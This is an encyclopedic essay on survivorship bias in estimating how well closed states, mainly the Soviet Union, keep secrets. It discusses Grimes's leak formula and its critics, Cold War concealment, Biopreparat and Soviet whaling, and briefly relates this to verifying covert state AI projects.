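# Survivorship bias in judging how well closed states keep secrets

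## How a closed state's secrets become known, and which are missing from the record

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group from the members that reached the record. It affects any judgment of how well closed states keep secrets, because outsiders can study only the secrets they eventually heard about. Many of these came to light through leaks, so leaked secrets are overrepresented in the record. Most of the cases come from the Soviet Union, which kept an enormous number of secrets over seventy-four years and then collapsed, after which historians could read some of its files. Historians still disagree about whether the record shows that large secrets get out sooner or later. Some conclude that it does, while others think that the best-kept secrets are missing from the count, or that foreign intelligence services learned much more than they have admitted.

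### Closed states, leaks and disclosures

A closed state is one without a free press, independent courts or open archives. Outsiders can learn a lot about an open state from newspapers, lawsuits and records requests, but for a closed state they depend mainly on spies, defectors, technical collection (satellite photographs, intercepted radio traffic) or the state's collapse.

The Soviet Union was an extreme example. According to Harrison's *Secret Leviathan*, a history of Soviet secrecy, that secrecy began with state ownership. By 1937 official statistics, somewhat inflated, put the socialist share of the economy at 99%, so information that private firms would hold elsewhere belonged to the government. Censors read nearly everything before it was printed. The Russian Empire had employed 46 censors in 1917; Glavlit, the Soviet censorship office, had at least 70,000 staff in the 1960s, according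 to a contemporary estimate. Party members followed a code of silence, *konspiratsiia* or "conspirativeness", and shared secrets only with those who strictly needed them. The secret police supervised a secret department in every state enterprise and office. Even copying was suspect. When a Soviet engineer built a photocopier in the 1950s and colleagues began asking for copies of foreign journal articles, the KGB, the security police, ordered it dismantled.

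A secret leaks when it reaches anyone not allowed to know it, whether a foreign intelligence service or the public. Disclosure comes when the secret, or the fact that it leaked, enters the public record, which can be decades later. During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German military communications, which was a leak on a large scale. The public knew little about it until 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham described the codebreakers' work in a memoir, as Bergien recounts in *Intelligence History*. A historian counting Germany's leaks in 1970 would therefore have had no reason to include it.

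It also matters how much has leaked. A secret has three grades, and the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes it, can illustrate all of them:

- **Existence** is the fact that a programme exists: the Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, yet ran Biopreparat covertly from 1973 to 1991.
- **Scale** is how large the programme is: Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people.
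- **Content** is what the programme knows or has built: Soviet scientists prepared some of its biological agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

Pozen (2010), a legal scholar, draws a similar distinction in *Deep Secrecy*. He calls a secret deep when outsiders do not suspect that it exists, and shallow when they know that officials are withholding something but not what it is. Most state secrets fall between the two, and Pozen places them by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. Outsiders have no reason to search for a deep secret, but once its existence leaks, they can try to find out its scale and content.

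Pozen also describes a difficulty in counting secrets, which he calls the problem of specification. Hardly any secret is deep if it is described generally enough. Everyone assumed that the Soviet Union had hidden weapons work of some kind, and on that description Biopreparat was never much of a secret. Described more narrowly, by individual institute, agent or missile, it contained hundreds of secrets. Historians therefore need at least to specify which secret they mean, and at what level of detail, before they can judge whether it leaked.

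Penetrability is the chance per year that outsiders learn a secret of a given grade from a given kind of programme. Small yearly chances add up, so at a constant 5% outsiders would have about a 64% chance of learning the secret within twenty years. But there is no reason to expect the same figure for all programmes. Pozen points out that each additional insider is another possible source of a leak, and that more insiders also communicate more, which gives outsiders more to pick up. The type of person matters too. An intelligence officer among colleagues is more likely to keep a secret than a government lawyer with a duty to enforce the law.

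### The bombers, and why the secrets are the other way round

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald had damage reports only from the bombers that came back. Planes hit in the most vulnerable places tended not to return, so he worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of different parts of a plane despite the missing reports. Popular versions of the story include much invention, as Casselman complains in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, but Wald's memoranda and a later note by W. Allen Wallis, who recorded the work of Wald's research group, confirm the core of the story.

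Judging secrecy from known cases involves the same statistical mistake as judging bombers only from those that returned, except that the known cases are mostly secrets that failed. A case enters the literature when a defector describes a laboratory or a satellite photographs a factory. Laboratories that nobody described and factories that nobody recognised are missing from the record. Someone who studies ten famous exposures may therefore learn a great deal about how secrets get out and still not know how often they do.

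Fame also distorts the sample. Bergien observes that historians have always studied the great spies first and given less attention to humbler informers, including hundreds of employees of East German state industries who reported to Western services. Some of those reports, taken together, may have been worth more than those of the famous spies.

### Four possible outcomes

A secret may leak or hold, and in either case the public may or may not find out, which gives four possible outcomes. The last column of the table divides 100 hypothetical secrets among them.

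| Outcome | Who can see it | Secrets out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked and disclosed | Everyone, including historians | 25 |
| Leaked and never disclosed | The recipient and the source; sometimes the state that lost the secret | 15 |
| Kept and later disclosed | Insiders at the time, everyone afterwards | 20 |
| Kept and still unknown | Insiders only, while they live and their files exist | 40 |

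Biopreparat belongs in the top row because defectors told Western intelligence agencies about the programme, and the story has since become public. Glavlit belongs there too, although its secret leaked abroad while it was still largely kept at home. Harrison searched a corpus of Russian books and found that mentions of the office almost vanished after 1930 and returned only in the late 1980s, but a Soviet science journalist who defected to Britain in 1966 wrote about it for Western readers.

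Leaks that were never disclosed are hard to study because the people who know about them have a professional duty to say nothing. Many in the intelligence world would like to keep files on informers from historians "preferably forever", in Bergien's phrase. In Germany, independent historians can be refused informer files more than seventy years old, even when an official historical commission has already used them. The state that lost the secret may not know about the leak either. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, warns that organisations tend to underestimate how many insiders have betrayed them, because the most capable ones may never be detected and organisations take the lack of evidence as reassurance.

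This produces a second kind of error, separate from missing cases. Suppose an opened Soviet file reveals a weapons plant that a Western service had known about for years but never disclosed. Unless someone opens the Western file as well, historians will wrongly count the plant as a secret that was kept.

The code of conspirativeness seems to have been kept secret, at least from Western scholars, and disclosed later. In September 1990 the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick was reading in the archive of Sverdlovsk, a provincial capital until then closed to foreigners, when she found an instruction from the early 1930s on handling "conspiratorial documents". The phrase was new to her and to the archive's director, and it puzzled her because the party had already been in power for fifteen years when the instruction was written.

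No one can give an example of a secret that is still unknown. One can only say where such secrets might be. According to Bergien, the files of the KGB and the GRU (Soviet military intelligence) remain basically off-limits. Other secrets may have survived only in the memories of people now dead.

### What the record does to the numbers

In the imaginary set of 100 secrets, 40 leaked and 60 held. Historians know about 25 of the leaks and 20 of the secrets that held, so the leak rate among known secrets is 56%, compared with a true rate of 40%. A historian who relies on the known cases will overestimate the chance of a leak by about two fifths, even if the record of every case is accurate.

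The mistake comes from unequal chances of disclosure. Of the leaked secrets, 25 in 40 reached the record, or 62.5%; of the kept ones, 20 in 60, or about 33%. In general, if *L* secrets leaked and *K* held, and the public learns of a fraction *a* of the leaks and a fraction *b* of the secrets that held, then

share of leaks in the record = *aL* / (*aL* + *bK*).

When *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel, and the record gives the true rate, *L* / (*L* + *K*). Historians could estimate the rate without bias even from a record that held only a tenth of the leaked secrets and a tenth of the kept ones, though with a wide margin of error.

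The bias can run in either direction. Suppose the true rate is still 40%, but intelligence services guard their successes so well that only 10 of the 40 leaks become public, while archivists release 30 of the 60 secrets that held. The record then contains 10 leaks among 40 known secrets, or 25%, and the closed state looks better at secrecy than it was. The direction of the bias in the real record depends on the sizes of *a* and *b*, and the competing views rest on different values for these, often unstated.

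Wald had an advantage over historians of the Soviet Union because the air force knew how many planes it had sent out. In the example that Casselman works through, 400 planes leave and 380 return, so we know that 20 were lost even though nobody can inspect them. No historian knows how many secrets the Soviet Union had. We know the 15 and the 40 in the table only because the example is invented.

Getting from the 40% to penetrability takes another step, because penetrability is a yearly chance. A secret that held for two years and one that held for fifty both count as kept. Statisticians account for the difference in duration by estimating a leak hazard, which is the chance that a secret still kept at the start of a year leaks during it. They treat secrets that had not leaked when observation ended as censored cases, meaning their full lifetimes are unknown.

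### Why 1991 matters

Before the Soviet collapse, outsiders usually learned of a Soviet secret because the secrecy had failed. In the terms of the example, *b* was close to zero. Suppose that in 1985 the public knew of the same 25 leaks but of only 2 secrets that had held. Leaks would have made up 25 of the 27 known cases, or 93%, and a reader could have concluded that the Soviet Union could hide almost nothing. If the archives then opened and revealed 18 more secrets that had held, the figure would drop to 56%, even though the Soviet Union's ability to keep secrets had not changed.

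When the Soviet state fell in December 1991, Harrison writes, its secret records were "abruptly exposed" to scholars. Archivists releasing government decrees had no particular reason to sort them by whether a foreign intelligence service had already seen them. The collapse was therefore an audit, meaning a later look inside a state, through opened archives or inspection, that shows what it had hidden, whether or not those secrets had leaked.

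Even career specialists can badly misjudge how much of a closed state's record they have not seen. The economic historian R. W. Davies had worked from 3,990 published decrees of the Soviet government and its main economic committee, issued between 1930 and 1941, and had supposed that these were a high proportion of the total. The total turned out to be 32,415, including more than 5,000 top secret decrees, so Davies and his colleagues had been reading about one in eight. The unpublished decrees had not necessarily all stayed secret, since a Western service might have obtained some of them, and most carried only the mild marking "for official use only".

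The opened files also revealed old leaks. Historians have used the records of communist security services to reconstruct Western espionage, including scientific spying by the CIA and Britain's MI6 in early East Germany. An audit can therefore raise *a* as well as *b*. The archives that opened after 1991 are far from complete, but they remain the best available check on a record made up largely of failures, because so many of the secrets in them became known for reasons unrelated to whether they had leaked.

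### The record in arguments about AI

People now draw on this history in arguments about state AI projects. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could police an international halt to the most advanced AI work. Scher counts among the main threats a covert AI project, one whose existence or scale a state hides from other states. Scher thinks such research would be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace. *Governing dual-use technologies* cites Biopreparat to show how large a violation can go unnoticed when a treaty has no means of verification. In discussing theft, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* cites the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme, as one precedent.

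## The view that large secrets get out

One common view is that a secret gets out if enough people know it for long enough, because any of them could leak it in any year and one leak is enough. Suppose that each person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of giving it away. If 50 people keep the secret for ten years, the chance of a leak is about 0.05%. If 50,000 people keep it for twenty years, the chance is about 63%.

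People who hold this view point to the many agents inside secret Soviet programmes. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, gave missile manuals to British and American officers in 1961 and 1962. Dmitri Polyakov, who became a general in the same service, worked for the Americans for about two decades. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar design bureau, photographed documents for the CIA from 1979 to 1985. Proponents also cite the hundreds of informers in East German state industries whom Bergien describes. They argue that if one of the most heavily policed states in history could not keep its own officers and engineers quiet, it could hardly have hidden anything that tens of thousands of people knew.

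The list is impressive, but it leaves out the secrets that never leaked. It also leans towards agents who failed in the end. The KGB caught Penkovsky, Polyakov and Tolkachev, and all three were executed.

### The argument from leaky bureaucracies

Philosophers came to the same question through conspiracy theories. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Karl Popper thought that few conspiracies succeed because few things turn out exactly as people intend. His point is about plans going wrong, which can happen even when they stay completely secret. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, brought in the difficulty of keeping people quiet.

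Keeley's main example is the theory that agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), an American law enforcement agency, knew in advance about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and covered this up. At first the theory requires only a few agents and their superiors to be involved. When the FBI investigates and reports no such plot, the believer has to add the FBI to the conspiracy, and when journalists find nothing either, the believer has to add them too. Keeley thinks the theory should become less believable as the supposed conspiracy grows, because the believer ends up distrusting nearly every institution that establishes facts.

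Keeley also doubts that the ATF could have kept such a secret. He thinks one agent in Oklahoma would surely have told a reporter, or at least a lover or a relative. Even military and intelligence agencies, he writes, are "plagued with leaks and rumors", because they contain too many people with too many different aims for anyone to control. But he does not claim that this settles every case. Watergate and Iran-Contra were real conspiracies, and in both, officials held off investigators for a time. He advises following a theory over the years to see how much distrust it comes to require.

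This reasoning relies on institutions that a closed state lacks. Keeley names a press that competes for scoops, agencies that investigate and publish, and private citizens who make inquiries. When such people look hard and find nothing, their failure is evidence that there is nothing to find. Soviet newspapers' silence about a weapons plant was not evidence that the plant didn't exist, because censorship could explain the silence without an ever-growing conspiracy.

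In *Conspiracy Theories* (2009), the law professors Sunstein and Vermeule make this claim only about open societies. They argue that people who believe in government plots overrate the competence and discretion of officials. They think there is plenty of evidence that government action in an open society "does not usually remain secret for very long". They also suggest that people without civil liberties have more reason to accept conspiracy theories, because they have fewer sources of information.

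Even for open societies, Sunstein and Vermeule assert the claim more than they test it. They set true conspiracy theories aside to concentrate on false and harmful ones, so they never count how many government secrets lasted or for how long. The true ones they mention include MKULTRA, the CIA's drug experiments of the 1950s, which the *Washington Post* described in detail in 1977. Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, accuses them of shifting between two meanings of "conspiracy theory", which gives all conspiracy theories the bad reputation of the false ones.

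### Grimes's formula

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) turns the intuition that large secrets get out into a formula. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have come to light by now. He assumes that the people involved generally try to keep the secret and that a leak from any one of them would expose it. He leaves out discovery by outsiders.

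Let *N* people know the secret, and let *p* be the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year. One person stays silent for the year with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one leak during the year is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks arrive at random at that rate, as in a Poisson process, the standard model for rare and independent events. This gives

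chance of exposure by year *t* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]).

To estimate *p*, he used three American scandals.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p*, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
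| Misleading forensic work at the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes deliberately uses high headcounts. The 30,000 figure is the NSA's entire staff, and 6,700 is the present-day officer corps of the whole US Public Health Service, although a much smaller division ran the Tuskegee study. When more people share a secret that lasted six years, each person appears less likely to reveal it, so high headcounts lower *p* and favour the conspirators. Grimes then assumes that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solves for *p*. He calls the result a lower bound, which is too strong because a secret can also come out early through bad luck.

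He applied the lowest of the three values, from PRISM, to NASA's peak workforce of 411,000. On these figures, a faked moon landing would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A suppressed cancer cure, known to 714,000 drug company employees, would have reached the same chance in 3.2 years.

In March 2016 Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, repaired the formula for groups that change in size. The original multiplied the whole elapsed time by the leak rate of the current year. As conspirators died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out fell with their numbers. For 5,000 people with a *p* of 5 in a million, it peaked at 38% after 29 years and then declined, which is impossible, because an exposed secret does not become secret again. The corrected formula adds up the risk over time:

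chance of exposure by year *t* = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*(*s*)] d*s*),

where *N*(*s*) is the number of people who know the secret at time *s*. The curves now only rise. When *N* is constant, the integral reduces to the original formula, so the moon-landing figure did not change.

### Reworking the moon-landing figure

The correction left another mistake in place. Grimes uses the probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* as a yearly rate of leaks, although a rate can exceed 1 and a probability cannot. His formula therefore allows at most one leak a year on average, however many people share the secret, so a 95% chance of exposure always takes at least three years. This is why the cancer plot, with 300,000 more people than the moon hoax, lasts almost as long. Grimes uses the same term again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

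If each person has a yearly chance *p* of leaking, the correct probability that a secret shared by *N* people is exposed within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). With 411,000 people and a *p* of 4.09 in a million, we should expect about 1.7 leaks a year, and the chance of exposure reaches 95% after about 1.8 years, half the time Grimes found. His formula gives a similar answer, 1.9 years, if the same risks are counted in months instead of years, but the result of a sound formula would not depend on the choice of unit.

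This correction supports the view that large secrets get out, since it makes their estimated lifetimes even shorter. The missing cases weaken that view by much more. All three of Grimes's secrets came out. Suppose that for each of them, nine others were kept by the same number of people for the same number of years and never leaked. The same number of leaks would then be spread over ten times as many person-years, and *p* would be a tenth of his estimate.

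| Equal secrets that held, for each one exposed | *p*, per million | Years to a 95% chance of exposure, Grimes's formula | Years, adding individual risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.09 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 0.409 | 19 | 18 |
| 99 | 0.0409 | 180 | 178 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because nobody can count the secrets that are still kept and so calculate what fraction of conspiracies come to light. Hagen (2022) makes this a central objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, building on earlier work by Coady. Hagen adds that intelligence agencies presumably run covert operations all the time, and that exposures of them seem fairly rare.

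Grimes concedes that relying on exposed cases may make *p* too high, but he thinks his cautious assumptions elsewhere outweigh this, and he notes that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. Watergate is another exposed case, so it has the same bias. His high headcounts, which make *p* too low, are a better defence. If only 3,000 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, then *p* for those people was ten times his estimate, which would offset nine hidden secrets for each exposed one.

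Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, argues that a larger sample of scandals would not solve the problem. Secrets may stay hidden because their keepers choose confidants more carefully or punish talkers more harshly, in which case a hundred exposed scandals would mislead us as badly as three. Ross sees no feasible way to estimate *p* at present. This seems too pessimistic for states that have collapsed, because audits such as the opening of the Soviet archives add secrets that held to the sample, including the years in which many people knew something and nobody leaked it. Statisticians have estimators that can use such cases, but Grimes had no cases of this kind.

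### How many people really know

Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, objects that Grimes confuses the size of a conspiracy with its structure. A conspiracy can employ many people while only a few know its aim, and some may not realise they are part of one. Grimes counts everyone at NASA, even though a payroll clerk would not have known if the landing had been faked. Hagen guesses that perhaps no more than a few hundred people would have been in a position to reveal a hoax.

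With 400 people and Grimes's *p*, a hoax at NASA would take about 1,800 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. But that calculation uses the whole workforce at the NSA and only the people who would have known at NASA. If we count only those who knew at both agencies, and suppose that 300 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, *p* rises to about 409 in a million and the hoax would reach 95% in about 20 years. Grimes's original comparison of one whole workforce with another is therefore less absurd than his critics make it sound. It works if similar shares of the two workforces knew, but there is no particular reason to think that they would, especially if the organisers of a hoax had planned from the start to tell as few people as possible.

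Grimes's formula does not support the view for small groups. Ross calculates that a secret among 100 people would have only about a 4% chance of coming out in a century. Grimes writes that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable", but his formula gives 1,000 people only a 4% chance of exposure in ten years. His warning makes sense only for conspirators who want to keep the risk below 5%, the threshold he uses to calculate the largest safe group. Grimes also suggests that conspiracies stay secret mainly because few people know about them, and his critics partly agree. Hagen accepts that a larger conspiracy is more likely to come out if everything else is equal.

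Officials in a secret weapons programme usually divide the work so that most people see only their own part. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how these compartments limited the damage from any one leak. The number of people who could leak a secret therefore depends on which secret it is. Thousands may know that a programme exists, while only a few dozen know what it has built. The argument that a secret will get out because many people know it is much stronger for a programme's existence than for what it has built.

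### Leaks that nobody acted on

Grimes assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen shows that this was not true even of Grimes's own examples. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed parts of the surveillance. These disclosures had little effect until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, produced documents in 2013. Peter Buxtun, the Public Health Service employee who exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, had tried several times before to expose it. A group of Black professionals sent an editorial denouncing the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI laboratory and was vindicated years after the FBI had fired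 him.

Dentith makes the related complaint that Grimes's formula is about conspirators who give themselves away. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were not conspirators; they found out what others were doing and objected. Hagen thinks Grimes can answer this, because all three at least worked in or for the institutions concerned. The Tuskegee study is still an odd example of a secret, because the doctors deceived the patients but published the results in medical journals throughout.

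These cases support the view that large secrets get out, in that they suggest people talk earlier and more often than Grimes assumes. He starts from the date when a scandal broke and ignores the failed attempts to expose it before then. But the cases also show that talk alone may not bring a secret out. For state secrets, the fact that people talk probably matters more, because a foreign intelligence service does not need to persuade a newspaper editor or a parliament. It can check what one source says against other sources and satellite photographs, and ask for documents. Services sometimes dismiss good information, but they have a strong reason to take an engineer's story seriously.

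Hagen also disputes the 25 years that Grimes gives for Tuskegee. Grimes counts from 1947, when he considers that the study became unethical because penicillin was available. Health officials had been deceiving the men since 1932, so the deception lasted 40 years. Hagen regards this as a simple proof that Grimes's analysis fails. He argues that if 6,700 people could keep a secret for four decades, nobody can dismiss a theory about a similar conspiracy merely because it has not been exposed. Hagen's correction is right, but he concludes too much from it. Using 40 years lowers *p* to 2.6 in a million and raises the moon-landing figure only from 3.7 to 4.6 years. Even with Grimes's original *p*, a secret with 6,700 keepers has about a one-in-three chance of lasting 40 years, so a single case like Tuskegee is not very surprising. It does make Grimes's claim that conspiracies of more than 1,000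 people soon fail look careless.

An exposure may also come too late to matter. Hagen reports Coady's argument that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their purpose, so a conspiracy that comes to light has not necessarily failed. Hagen's example is the propaganda that preceded the Iraq war, which some fairly mainstream sources accepted as a genuine conspiracy only after it had achieved its purpose. This objection does not affect whether a forty-year-old theory is true, because a late exposure still counts as an exposure. But a government worried about a rival's weapons needs to know how likely a leak is in the first few years, and the view that large secrets get out sooner or later does not provide that estimate.

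### From American scandals to a police state

None of Grimes's three whistleblowers lived in a police state. Ross's point about harsher punishments applies strongly here, since Whitehurst lost his job but Tolkachev was executed. A Soviet engineer also had no free newspaper or independent court to take his documents to. Grimes's data cover only public exposure, which the Soviet authorities had made very difficult before the late 1980s. All of this should make *p* lower.

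Other differences make exposure more likely. Western services looked for Soviet insiders, paid them and sometimes smuggled them out, and Grimes's model excludes such outsiders. Soviet secrecy also took a great many people to run, and staff in a factory's secret department had to know at least that the factory had something to hide.

The risk of exposure may also change from year to year, though Grimes assumes it stays constant. Ross argues that someone who has kept quiet for years will probably go on doing so, and that conspirators can frighten one another into silence. Secrets that survive their early years would then last longer than the formula predicts. But a regime that relies on fear can weaken, and many people may then start talking at about the same time.

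The general form of the argument therefore applies to closed states, but Grimes's value of *p* does not. Biopreparat had 50,000 employees and operated for eighteen years. If every employee had known the secret and leaked it at Grimes's rate, his formula would put the chance of exposure by the end at 96%. Biopreparat did leak, as the model predicts, but other Soviet secrets lasted for decades. A group of 50,000 would have an even chance of keeping a secret for twenty years if each member's yearly chance of leaking it were about 0.7 in a million, roughly a sixth of Grimes's figure. That difference is small compared with the sixtyfold range of *p* across his own three cases, all from the same open society.

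## The view that the best-kept secrets are missing

People who hold the opposing view point out that Grimes's data leave out the secrets nobody has heard of, which are the cases that would correct his estimate. They argue that a list of leaks cannot show that the Soviet Union leaked often, and they need not claim that it rarely did.

American intelligence agencies accepted this logic early. In the mid-1960s the CIA and its partner agencies wrote a top secret estimate, which the State Department later published as *Soviet Capabilities for Concealing Strategic Weapon Programs*. The agencies began by conceding that they would not know about a weapon system the Soviets had completely hidden, and that nobody could prove this had never happened. They thought Soviet concealment worked best during research and development, and less well once a weapon reached testing. They did not believe the Soviets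 had hidden any large-scale deployment.

The agencies held that last belief because they collected information in many different ways, and hiding a whole programme from all of them would have been complicated and expensive. But they would have been just as confident if the Soviets had succeeded in hiding one.

### Why past detections may mislead

Amrom Katz, a physicist who helped develop America's reconnaissance satellites, went further in a paper he wrote in about 1970 for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites. American agencies had regularly found Soviet bombers and missiles, and Katz thought the Soviets had, in a peculiar way, cooperated. A weapon deters only an enemy who knows about it, so Soviet leaders needed Washington to have a roughly correct picture of their forces. They could parade missiles through Red Square, but a parade didn't show how many they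 had, and the world trusted American figures more than Soviet ones.

Katz meant that the Soviets had no strong reason to hide their main forces completely, not that they had made detection easy. If so, the agencies' success with missiles is weak evidence that they would find something the Soviets badly wanted to hide, such as a weapon they had promised by treaty not to build.

Katz tried to make his audiences less confident by describing a way to hide 500 missiles in ordinary light-manufacturing buildings. Workers would run a normal factory around the edges of each building during the day, then dig a pit in the middle at night, when satellites could see nothing, vacuum up the soil and install a missile. Listeners often agreed that ten missiles might escape notice this way, but not 500. If each missile had a 1% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99^500,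 or about 99%.

Katz replied that this calculation works only for identical and independent events. All 500 sites would use the same method, so if it hid one site from the satellites, it would probably hide the rest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method works everywhere and a 10% chance that a flaw reveals every site. Each missile then has a 10% chance of discovery, ten times higher than before, but the chance that all 500 stay hidden is 90%. Grimes's formula has the same weakness, because it treats every insider as an independent risk.

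The scheme would work better against cameras than against people, because it would take thousands of builders and soldiers, any of whom could defect and describe the method. Washington would then have a report of the scheme, but Katz thought it would be hard to use, because Washington would probably have given up the right to inspect sites on the ground.

Katz also suggested an experiment that would avoid the problem of the missing cases. In 1961 he proposed that a US Army team secretly build missile sites somewhere in a quarter of a million square miles of American territory while an Air Force team searched for them. The organisers would know how many sites there were, so they could calculate the share the searchers had missed, which nobody can do for a real adversary. By 1970 Katz had briefed about a hundred audiences on the idea, but nobody had tried it.

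Intelligence agencies also had little incentive to look for successful deceptions. Bruce (2020) points out in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* that anyone who uncovers one also exposes an earlier intelligence failure, so the work wins few allies. Bruce, a former CIA deception analyst, recalls that the agency had no analytical unit for the subject until 1982 and that the unit had fewer than ten analysts.

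One of Bruce's examples is a group of deep underground command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, from which Soviet leaders could have directed a nuclear war. The Soviets began building such facilities in the late 1940s and made this group look like research centres from above. American analysts looked at the sites for years without understanding them, until a US Air Force group compared ten years of satellite photographs in the early 1980s and worked out what they were for.

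But people can take this suspicion too far. Because a perfectly kept secret leaves no evidence, anyone can imagine as many as they like. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence until 1974, believed in a Soviet master plot of deception, and the CIA spent a decade doubting the defector Yuri Nosenko. Bruce thinks this did so much damage that many CIA officers afterwards resisted the whole subject. To be more than a suspicion, the view needs examples of secrets that were kept for a long time and later came out, and the Soviet Union provides at least four.

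### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning germ weapons, in 1972. Its army had been working on such weapons since the 1920s. In 1973 the government founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other microbiological products. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, had persuaded the leadership that the new science of genetic engineering could produce better weapons. A civilian organisation could recruit good biologists and buy foreign equipment while attracting less attention than the army would.

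Most of Biopreparat's 50,000 or so employees did not know its full purpose. Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who helped run the programme and later wrote a memoir, described two cover stories. Outsiders and junior staff heard that the institutes did civilian research, while staff with some clearance heard that the institutes were developing defences against enemy germ weapons. Only a smaller group knew that the Soviet Union was preparing its own germ weapons.

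Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of that smaller group, and the chance of exposure depends on it. At Grimes's rate, exposure was very likely only if all 50,000 employees knew. If 5,000 did, they would have had about a 72% chance of keeping the secret for sixteen years, the time it took for a senior insider to defect.

An accident nearly exposed the weapons work much earlier. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Compound 19 belonged to the army's own programme, but a proven leak of weapons anthrax would have brought suspicion on everything connected with it. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB took away hospital records.

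Russian émigré publications in West Germany reported the outbreak within a year, and in March 1980 the American government asked Moscow for an explanation. Moscow again blamed infected meat. This was a good cover story because livestock in the region did catch anthrax and people can catch it from eating them. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. Some independent scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible, especially after Soviet doctors presented their evidence in the United States in 1988.

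The cover story collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said the military had caused it. Meselson then took a team to the city. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB, and the samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

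In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson and colleagues (1994) mapped where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the compound. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction that day. The outbreak itself stayed secret for less than a year, but outsiders argued about its cause for more than a decade.

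Western services had known some of this all along. American analysts had suspected the army laboratories at Sverdlovsk, Kirov and Zagorsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea, on little firm evidence. From 1984 the American government publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. But the services had not understood that Biopreparat's civilian institutes formed a second, very large weapons programme, as Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

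Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to France. He told the British how the institutes fitted together and described work on plague bacteria that could resist antibiotics. Margaret Thatcher and George Bush raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990. In January 1991 a British and American team visited four of the institutes, where their hosts denied that any weapons work had taken place. The public heard little about Pasechnik until after the Soviet collapse.

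Ken Alibek, formerly Kanatzhan Alibekov, had been Biopreparat's first deputy director and supplied much more detail. In late 1991 he joined a Soviet visit to American sites that Moscow suspected of making germ weapons, and found that the Americans had abandoned them or converted them to other uses. He moved to the United States in 1992 and told intelligence officials about Biopreparat's production plants and the agents it had developed. He went public in 1998. Other specialists have disputed some of his claims, particularly about the most advanced engineered viruses. The Russian army's laboratories have never opened to foreign inspectors, so parts of the programme may still be secret.

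Biopreparat partly supports the view that well-kept secrets are missing from the record. The Soviet Union hid the nature of this enormous organisation for sixteen years from governments that already suspected the country of making germ weapons. The secret might have lasted until the Soviet collapse if Pasechnik had not defected. But it came out as people who think bureaucracies leak would expect, when someone who knew it decided to talk.

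### The whales

Soviet whaling is a better example of a secret that held, because neither a spy nor a defector exposed it. For decades Soviet fleets killed protected species, undersized animals and far more whales than their quotas allowed, and sent false figures to the international bodies that managed whaling. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) estimates that the fleets caught about 534,000 whales between 1948 and 1979, about 179,000 of which the Soviet Union did not report. The falsification was worst for humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere, where the fleets reported 2,710 and killed more than 48,000.

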